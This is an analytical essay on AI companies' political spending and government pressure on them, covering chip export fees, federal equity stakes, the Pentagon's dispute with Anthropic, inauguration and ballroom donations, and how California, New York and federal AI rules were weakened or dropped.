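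One group, Innovation Council Action, does connect election money to an official's wishes. The non-profit, backed by White House AI adviser David Sacks, plans to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose. It does not have to report its finances the way a super PAC does. An AI company that needed a decision from the White House would have a reason to give to the group without being asked, and the public might never find out about the donation.

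## What governments have demanded from AI firms

Private donors started most of the AI industry's election spending, but some of the industry's biggest dealings with the federal government began with a request from an official. Since 2025 officials have sought a percentage of chip companies' revenue, equity in those companies, and new terms in an AI developer's contract. The White House has also asked for gifts. In each case the official had a power that could hurt the company far more than agreeing would.

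What an official can gain depends on who controls the money. A president can take political credit for a payment to the Treasury, but Congress decides how to spend it. He has much more freedom with money that he or his allies control.

| Payment or concession | Who controls it | What companies have given |
|---|---|---|
| A share of chip sales to China | The Treasury | Probably little so far, because few chips have shipped |
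| Company shares | The federal government | About a tenth of Intel, and stakes or warrants in dozens of other companies |
| Permission to use AI models for any lawful purpose | The Pentagon | Anthropic refused |
| Gifts to the 2025 inauguration | A committee the president-elect chose | Often $1 million from each large company |
| Gifts to super PACs | The president's political allies | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from a few executives |
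| Gifts for the White House ballroom | A White House account the president controls | At least $333 million in commitments from all donors |

### Fifteen percent of chip sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China and AMD from selling its MI308 there, citing national security. It announced in July that sales could resume. On August 11 Trump said the two companies would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By his account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for permission to sell the H20, and he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". Trump first asked for 20 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

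Trump justified the sales by saying that the H20 was obsolete and that China already had an equivalent. Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked the sales to a trade agreement on rare earth magnets. Nvidia said only that it followed the government's rules and that American technology should become the world's standard.

These are reasons to allow the sales but not to charge for them. Nvidia should not have needed permission to sell the H20 if it was harmless, and a payment would not make it safer if it was dangerous. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, and Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute both made this objection. The best argument for the fee is that access to China is a valuable privilege that only the government can grant, like the right to drill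 on federal land, so the public should share the proceeds. But Congress sets the terms for drilling on federal land, whereas Trump and Huang settled this figure between themselves.

The H20 looks more like a case of extraction than the H200 does, because Nvidia could sell it legally until April 2025. William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the think tank CSIS, points out in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that the companies had designed these chips to stay within limits the Biden administration set in 2022 and 2023. The government stopped the sales and then offered to allow them again in exchange for payment.

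The administration may have imposed the ban because it considered the chips dangerous or wanted something to trade with Beijing, rather than to raise money. Some career officials who handle export licences learned about the fee from the news, which suggests Trump improvised it. An improvised demand can still be extortionate, but this one is weak evidence that the administration planned to extort money.

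Lawyers raised two main objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, though Reinsch notes that many of these chips go directly from factories in Taiwan to China. The Export Control Reform Act also bars the government from charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. An official at the licensing agency told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the payment. That omission might have helped the government argue that the payment was not a licence fee, but it also left the government without an obvious legal right to the money.

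It was unclear who could bring these objections to court. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they had reportedly agreed to pay and still needed licences. Peter Harrell, a former Biden official, expected other exporters to sue if such fees became common. He also warned that agencies might approve dangerous exports for the cash. Sidak thought threatened companies would often do better in court, but that is less likely when they will soon need another decision from the same official.

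### From a fee to a tariff

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that he had refused to pay 15 percent of H20 sales because he saw no legal basis for it, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026). Trump had described the payment as already agreed. Either Trump announced it too early or Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had accepted terms that his lawyer would not carry out.

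The administration then turned to a 25 percent tariff as another way to collect. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the Democratic congressman who attended Teter's interview, said the administration devised the tariff after Teter objected. The Constitution lets the government tax imports, and chips made in Taiwan become imports if they pass through the United States on their way to China.

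The new rate applied to the H200, a more powerful chip. Huang testified that Trump started at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted. He called the opportunity to compete in China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that he considered the demand unusual but would comply if the government enacted it properly and applied it to the whole industry.

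The president could open at 50 percent because Nvidia could still be better off selling at that rate than not selling at all. Suppose an H200 sells for $25,000 and costs $10,000 to make. Nvidia earns $15,000 on each chip without the charge, $8,750 if the government takes 25 percent of the price, and $2,500 if it takes half. Much of the margin is quasi-rent, because Nvidia has already paid to design the chip.

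The H200 deal looks more like a purchased favour than the H20 deal does, because Nvidia was paying for permission it had not previously had. But the haggling makes it hard to believe that the rate reflected the security risk, since a chief executive's counteroffer does not reduce that risk.

Neither deal seems to have brought in much money. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. At $25,000 each, these would sell for $14.5 billion, of which the government would get about $3.6 billion. But sales have been minimal, partly because Beijing also controls them. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

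Huang's testimony is the best evidence about these negotiations, but he had reasons to favor Trump. He had resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump then joined an Nvidia board meeting by phone to argue for Huang's return. The board reinstated him within hours, and Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 percent. Before Huang testified, the White House sent his lawyers guidance that urged "thoughtful consideration" of what he disclosed. His lawyer said the White House had not told him to withhold anything.

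### The government as a shareholder

The government's stake in Intel set the precedent for such stakes in technology companies. In early August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, when the market price was close to $25. The money came from grants the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Trump later said that Tan came in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

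The Intel deal is a very clear example of a threat followed by payment and forbearance, though the shares went to the public rather than to Trump. The administration said taxpayers deserved something in return for the grants. Intel also had reasons to want the deal. It was losing money, it still had to meet conditions to collect much of the grants, and a government that owned a tenth of the company was unlikely to let it fail. Whether Intel paid a ransom depends largely on whether it would have received the grants anyway.

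*Corporate America's Trump trap* (Basu, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the government had arranged about $30 billion in shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later) across more than 40 companies.

In June 2026 Trump said that he was talking to the major AI companies about a "partnership" that could make the American public rich. Four people told the Washington Examiner that this surprised some of the companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*). There is a reasonable argument for public ownership, since a public stake would be one way to share the gains if AI makes a few companies enormously profitable while replacing many workers. But when a president announces a partnership before the companies have heard of it, declining could make them look unpatriotic.

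In December, about a week after Huang got his job back, Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. Cameron reports that White House officials considered the idea serious, though Trump had not yet raised it with the company. Such talk gives a company reason to stay on good terms with the White House, even though it isn't a demand.

Government stakes in AI firms also create a conflict of interest, even without extortion. Suppose the government owned 10 percent of an AI developer worth $800 billion, and a new safety rule would reduce the company's value by 5 percent. The rule would cost the government $4 billion as a shareholder. Officials would have a reason to weaken the rule even if the company didn't lobby them, and to regulate that company less strictly than its rivals.

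### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded a change in contract terms rather than money. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms prohibited customers from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the second day. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

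In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Trump banned the company across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. He and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied this and said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

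The courts have split, partly because they applied different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

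Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

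We can judge the government's conduct against that of an ordinary customer, which can cancel a contract over terms it dislikes and tell its contractors not to use the product on its work. Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business, so losing it was not extortion. But an ordinary customer can't stop its contractors from buying the product for unrelated work, or keep every other government agency from using it. Those measures threatened business unrelated to the disputed terms. A loss of billions of dollars would be at least ten times the value of the contract.

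Hegseth may well have believed what he said. He wanted the same language in every AI contract, which is evidence against a scheme aimed at one company, and nobody has suggested that he wanted money. The dispute therefore looks more like a sincere policy enforced too harshly than like rent extraction. But whatever he intended, punishing Anthropic makes later threats against other AI companies more believable.

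### Gifts to the president's projects

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000. These figures, from Public Citizen's *Trump’s Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations*, combine chief executives' gifts with those of their companies. If each company had been buying a particular favour, we would expect the amounts to vary more. The similar amounts look more like a standard fee for access, or a custom that no company wanted to be seen ignoring.

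Executives have given far more to political committees. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. He said their political giving reflected support for policies that advance American innovation. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, gave $445 million to Republican super PACs in the 2026 election cycle, Basu reports. There is no public evidence that an official demanded either gift. Musk is a committed partisan, so his giving may have little to do with his companies.

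Many more technology companies committed money to the ballroom. Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against Big Tech's power, summarises the leaked donor list that The Washington Post reported in October 2026. By its count, technology companies and their executives committed more than $126 million of the $333 million, or 38 percent. Nvidia and Apple committed $25 million each, Microsoft and Palantir $10 million each, and Amazon, Meta, Cisco and ServiceNow $5 million each.

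Another $22 million came from Google, which paid it to settle Trump's lawsuit over YouTube's suspension of his account after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. A company might settle a weak lawsuit to save legal costs, or because the person suing it runs the government that is pursuing antitrust cases against it.

Donors who asked to remain anonymous supplied at least $77 million for a building that the White House says it needs for large events. The pledge form lists Trump's top campaign fundraiser as the main contact, and the money passes through a non-profit into the White House account. The White House says that private donations spare taxpayers the cost, but they benefit the president more directly than the chip tariff does, even if he spends none of the money on himself.

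Salesforce, a business software company, made two commitments of $1 million each. Between the two commitments, the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $5.6 billion. The Pentagon said Salesforce was the only bidder. The timing suggests the contract could have been a reward, but Salesforce is a large supplier and might have won anyway. To tell which, we would need to know why nobody else bid and whether the Army paid too much.

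When companies pay both the Treasury and a president's project, the president can trade one payment for the other. On $14.5 billion of chip sales, each percentage point of the government's share is worth $145 million. A president who lowered that share from 25 to 24 percent in exchange for a $25 million gift would save the company almost six times what it gave, at taxpayers' expense. Nothing in the public record shows that Trump made such a trade, and he settled on a higher share after Nvidia's gift than he had announced before it. But outsiders would find such a trade very hard to detect when the two sides set the share in private.

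### Did donors' legal troubles disappear?

Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants tighter limits on corporate political money, compared the donors to Trump's inauguration with its database of federal enforcement. It found that 58 companies facing at least 88 federal investigations or lawsuits had together given $50 million, a third of the inauguration's corporate donations. When it did the count, early in Trump's term, the government had dropped cases against 11 of them and halted six more. Rick Claypool, a researcher at the group, said the companies were "trying to buy good will".

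Eleven of 58 is 19 percent, but that rate means little unless we know what happened to similar companies that gave nothing. If the government had dropped cases against 38 of 200 such companies, the rate would be the same 19 percent, and the gifts would appear to have made no difference. If it had dropped cases against only 10 of the 200, the rate for donors would be almost four times as high.

Even a gap that large could reflect the kinds of cases involved. Five of the 11 companies were in the crypto business, and the new administration had promised to go easier on the whole industry. Three were banks that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had sued before Trump's appointees cut back its work. One of the bureau's cases, over fraud on the payment service Zelle, named Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Public Citizen lists the first two as donors but not Wells Fargo, yet the bureau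 dropped the case against all three. A fair comparison would match donors with non-donors that faced the same agency over the same kind of conduct.

The AI companies on the list had not gained much by then. The Justice Department had dropped a demand that Google sell AI businesses, and a general freeze at the consumer bureau helped Meta. But the Federal Trade Commission still took Meta to trial in an antitrust case, and Public Citizen recorded no relief for Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Apple or Microsoft.

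A proper comparison could show that gifts helped the donors. Researchers would still have to judge the merits of each dropped case to tell whether the company had bought a favour or had paid to end a baseless case that was harming it unfairly.

Most of the cases began under Biden, whose officials received none of the money. This seems to be evidence against officials using the cases to extract money, but it does not rule that out, because later officials can profit by keeping an inherited case open. The best evidence of this would be an agency that planned to drop a case but delayed until the company had given money.

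### Investigating the donors

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and can issue subpoenas from January 3, 2027. Richard Blumenthal, who will chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to every publicly known ballroom donor on November 5. He gave them until January 4 to hand over records voluntarily and said the subcommittee would consider "alternative measures" after that (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses*, 2026).

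In a letter on November 11, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the White House "cajoled" companies into giving, but he also promised to pursue any company that had "enabled its boundless corruption". He wants to know whether the government dropped lawsuits, awarded contracts or ignored regulations in exchange for the money. Public Citizen's count can't answer that question, but the records could help because they may show who contacted whom and what each side expected.

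That letter was a reply to a threat from Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for southern Texas. Reitz had accused Blumenthal of harassing citizens and told him to preserve documents or face "significant legal consequences", according to Political Wire's *Blumenthal Faces Legal Threat Over Ballroom Inquiry* (2026). The Constitution shields members of Congress from prosecution for their legislative work, so Reitz's threat looks more like an attempt to discourage the inquiry than the start of a serious case, though he may have believed that donors needed protection. If it succeeded, companies that wanted to keep their dealings secret would benefit without having threatened anyone themselves.

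Democrats could also use investigations to pressure companies. An investigation is expensive and embarrassing, and a chairman can expand it or quietly drop it. Basu reports that companies that funded the ballroom are already hiring Democratic lobbyists. They may just want advice on how to respond, but a company that hires a chairman's former aides may also hope for gentler treatment.

So far the inquiry into the ballroom donations looks like oversight. Nobody has reported an offer to spare a company in exchange for money. Congress needs to know how these gifts work to write rules for them, and Blumenthal wrote to all the known donors, not just a few. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) documents that Republicans have also been asking about Nvidia's export compliance and the government's part in Huang's return, which makes it harder to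 dismiss the scrutiny of Nvidia as partisan revenge.

Basu expects Democrats to scrutinise AI executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, for pressing Trump to back off safety regulation. This is harder to defend than the other plans, because executives have a right to argue against regulation. Democrats could legitimately investigate whether the executives offered something in return, but punishing them for arguing against it would resemble the retaliation that Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case.

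Campaign finance reports will provide one test of the investigating committees' motives. If their members start collecting large contributions from companies that received letters, and those companies then drop out of the inquiry, the Democrats will have to explain why. It would be much harder to accuse a chairman of a shakedown if he refused such contributions and published what he found, including anything that embarrassed his own party's donors.

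## What has happened to AI rules and regulators

California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI that are weaker than bills their legislatures had already approved. Congress has refused to override state AI laws, even though an override was what the industry's largest donors most wanted. These outcomes don't establish whether political spending works, because officials in every case had other possible reasons for what they did. The biggest retreat, in California, also began almost a year before the first AI super PAC existed.

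### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. An early draft would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' annual certification reports, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

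Most of the industry wanted to stop the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), Meta argued that it would deter innovation, Google said it would make California one of the worst places to develop AI, and more than 130 startup founders complained that its language was vague. OpenAI supported some of the bill's aims but wanted the federal government to set the rules.

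Anthropic (2024) instead wrote to legislators in July, offering to support the bill if they made a long list of changes. Wiener amended the bill about three weeks later. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for a group that backed the bill, lists the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the table compares them with some of Anthropic's requests.

| What Anthropic asked for | What happened |
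|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over its main duties |
| Limit penalties before any harm occurs | Limited to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Drop references to perjury | Dropped |
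| Exempt developers who spend less than $10 million adapting someone else's model | Added |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents, instead of 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Fortune (2024) reports. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*.

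Defenders of lobbying say it informs legislators and corrects bad drafts, and this letter is a good example. Anthropic pointed out that one clause could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it. It also reported that using its own safety policy for a product launch had exposed many ambiguities, which few people outside the company could have known. The letter also served Anthropic's interests. A law that required a safety plan but let each company decide its contents would require little new work from a company that already had one.

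Other lobbying made legislators less well informed. Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false as true. Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway. This weakened the bill only a little, but it suggests that a misleading argument can work as well as a sound one.

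The amended SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

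Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which also covers only the most powerful models, regardless of where people use them. His stated objections to the first bill therefore can't explain both decisions. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of developers. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents, but the state does not decide what the plan must contain.

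SB 53 follows most of what Anthropic proposed in a 2024 letter. Anthropic proposed that companies publish their plans, that the state punish dishonesty about them, and that a company share liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan contributed to it. SB 53 contains versions of the first two but not the third, which Anthropic called the core of the proposal. Ordinary negligence law still applies. SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report incidents, which Anthropic sought in SB 1047 but did not get.

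Newsom had better evidence in 2025 than in 2024. After vetoing Wiener's previous bill, he appointed a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Those recommendations explain much of SB 53. But the panel also saw value in outside assessment, so its report doesn't explain why legislators deleted a requirement for outside audits from the bill that September. Technology companies had fought audits in earlier bills, and Meta had announced a California super PAC in August. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

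### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for amendments. The table compares the original and amended versions with the California bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
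| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the most important loss. Without it, New York can penalise a company for hiding a risk or breaking its own plan, but the Act does not forbid it to release a model whose dangers it has honestly described. The penalties are also small, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

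Industry groups had asked for a weaker law, and Leading the Future had named the bill's co-sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target a month before Hochul settled the amendments. Hochul was facing re-election and would have noticed this pressure. But she also had a legitimate reason to follow California, since companies had complained for years about conflicting state rules and a common standard would address that complaint. President Trump had also just ordered federal lawyers to look for state AI laws to challenge.

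New York kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law. Hochul could have copied California's 15-day deadline too if she had wanted only to please developers, so the result looks like a bargain in which the legislature also got something. We can't tell how much the threat of election spending affected the terms.

### Overriding the states

Companies that say they want one national standard have had less success in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. It failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican with her own bill to regulate technology companies, withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove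 the moratorium from the bill. A second attempt failed later that year, and Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules by the start of December 2026.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, so money and access were evidently not enough to pass it. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed it because they wanted to keep their own powers, and critics could point to popular child safety laws that it might have blocked. A lopsided vote can exaggerate the opposition, because senators have little reason to go on record supporting a measure they know will lose.

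Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The order can't repeal state laws, but it can make states spend money defending them in court.

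The pressure seems to have worked in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who used to work for Google, proposed a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to publish safety and child-protection plans and give whistleblowers legal protection. A House committee approved it unanimously, but The Next Web (2026) reports that it died after the White House intervened in February 2026. Developers avoided the new requirements without having to persuade Utah's legislature. No public evidence ties the intervention to a donation, and Trump had openly opposed state AI laws for months.

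### The safeguard in The Lever's report

According to a September 2026 story by Freddy Brewster in The Lever, an investigative news outlet, the Trump administration killed a rule on AI reporting as technology executives gave heavily to the president's political groups. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) uses the phrase "money in, regulations out" to summarise the story.

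The Commerce Department published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to report to the department every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results. The tests included checks of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether it could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The government would have kept the reports confidential, and the rule did not give it power to stop a release. The department had collected similar information once before, in a compulsory survey in January 2024.

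The reporting rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security never took effect. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing power to decide who must report. Brewster found documents showing that AI companies had also campaigned against the rule.

The timing weakens the claim that donations killed the reporting requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to require the reports. Trump promised at a rally that December to cancel the order on his first day in office (The Washington Times, 2024), and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He canceled the order within hours of his inauguration in January 2025 and reversed nearly 80 of Biden's other executive actions (Route Fifty's *Trump axes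 Biden's AI executive order*, 2025). Most of those other actions had nothing to do with AI.

The gifts itemised in Raw Story's summary come to $44 million, all to the super PAC MAGA Inc. Only $5 million of that, from a company linked to OpenAI's Sam Altman, arrived before Trump cancelled the order. The remaining $39 million came between March and September 2025. More than half of the total was the Brockmans' $25 million, which came less than three months before the department formally withdrew the rule in December. (The sums vary between accounts. Rashid (2026), in *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, has Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz giving about $6 million, where Raw Story has $9 million.)

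So most of this money can't have bought the decision that mattered, though a weaker version of the claim could still be true. Cancelling Biden's order removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to do so, which comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump's officials could have kept the rule or written their own, and his donors' wishes may have been one reason they didn't. Executives also donated in 2024, which might have helped keep Trump to a promise he had already made. A message connecting a donation to the withdrawal would be good evidence for this. It would also help to know whether, at about the same time, agencies withdrew other rules based on Biden's order that no rich donor cared about.

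### From no rules to the White House Accord

By late June 2026, some of the executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). The government imposed export controls on Anthropic that month after Amazon reported a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Neither government nor industry had an agreed way to judge how serious such a flaw was. One person familiar with the dispute thought a shared standard might have prevented the controls, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

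The two explanations of political spending are linked, because successful rent-seeking can make rent extraction easier. A company that pays to remove a rule may leave officials freer to make demands of it later, because it no longer has a published standard to appeal to. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) makes the similar point that without clear rules, companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

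The administration had started to reconsider its position that spring. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to a new frontier model. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and adds that David Sacks, who had pushed for deregulation, left as the White House's AI chief in late March. More security-minded officials took over his role. Neither article attributes the change to donations.

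Access to the president still mattered. In May, Trump shelved an order on government reviews of new models after technology executives objected, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In mid-September he was still dismissing calls for regulation, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

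Two weeks later, on September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline.

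By then several companies had asked for formal rules, but they got something softer. The rejected 2024 rule would have compelled them to send test results to the government. Under the Accord, they hire the auditors themselves and face no statutory penalty for breaking their voluntary commitments. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. But SB 53 had dropped audits altogether, so if the companies keep their promises, the Accord will have produced audits that California's legislature couldn't secure.

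Money is only one of several possible causes. Rashid mentions hacking incidents involving AI that had alarmed the public that month, and a midterm election was five weeks away. Companies that had watched the government take Anthropic's models offline may also have signed the voluntary commitment because they were afraid to refuse, though no public evidence shows that they were threatened.

### Research on influence without elections

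Much of the influence in these cases came through letters, meetings and technical advice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture American regulators. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others), thirteen direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of the information that officials receive. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none.

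These numbers measure what informed people think, not how often capture happens. The sample of seventeen is small, and the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. The results are useful mainly for suggesting where to look for capture.

Agencies invite public comments before they act, and a company could use these to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check, a tactic known as information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns, and used language models to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

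Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, after controlling for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small cluster of organisations made over half of the citations to commenters' own work. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

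That finding is reassuring only about comments, and companies may prefer to raise important points in meetings. The study covers only requests that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so a proposal that companies blocked might not be in the sample. A citation count also doesn't measure influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

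Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use their own safety evaluations and alignment methods to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Their paper analyses how this could work but doesn't estimate how often it happens. The Accord fits their description, but a sincere attempt to get some safeguards in place quickly while Congress was deadlocked would fit it too.

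### Weakening oversight without changing a law

Political spending could also weaken oversight without changing any statute. Legislators might avoid AI for fear of being treated as Bores was, but there is no good evidence that this has happened. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, according to The Next Web. Most of this activity came before the networks had spent much, so a fair test would compare the bills introduced in 2027 by legislators who do and don't face a competitive primary.

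Agencies may also have too few staff to check what companies tell them. Lawfare doubts that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could handle a proposed system in which companies would give the government access 90 days before release. Companies had recently released six models in about three months, so with 90-day reviews the centre would be working on about six models at once. If it couldn't review that many, it would have to rely on the companies' own tests. The shortage of staff is easier to document than the role of political spending in causing it. Lobbyists may be partly responsible for small budgets, but agencies would struggle to match AI companies' salaries even if nobody lobbied.

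A third possibility is that threatened companies keep quiet or comply only where officials are looking. After what followed Amazon's report in the Anthropic case, the next company to find a flaw in its own model may hesitate to tell the government. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Nobody has documented a company hiding a flaw for this reason, though successful concealment would be hard to observe. Anthropic itself challenged the government openly by suing the Pentagon.

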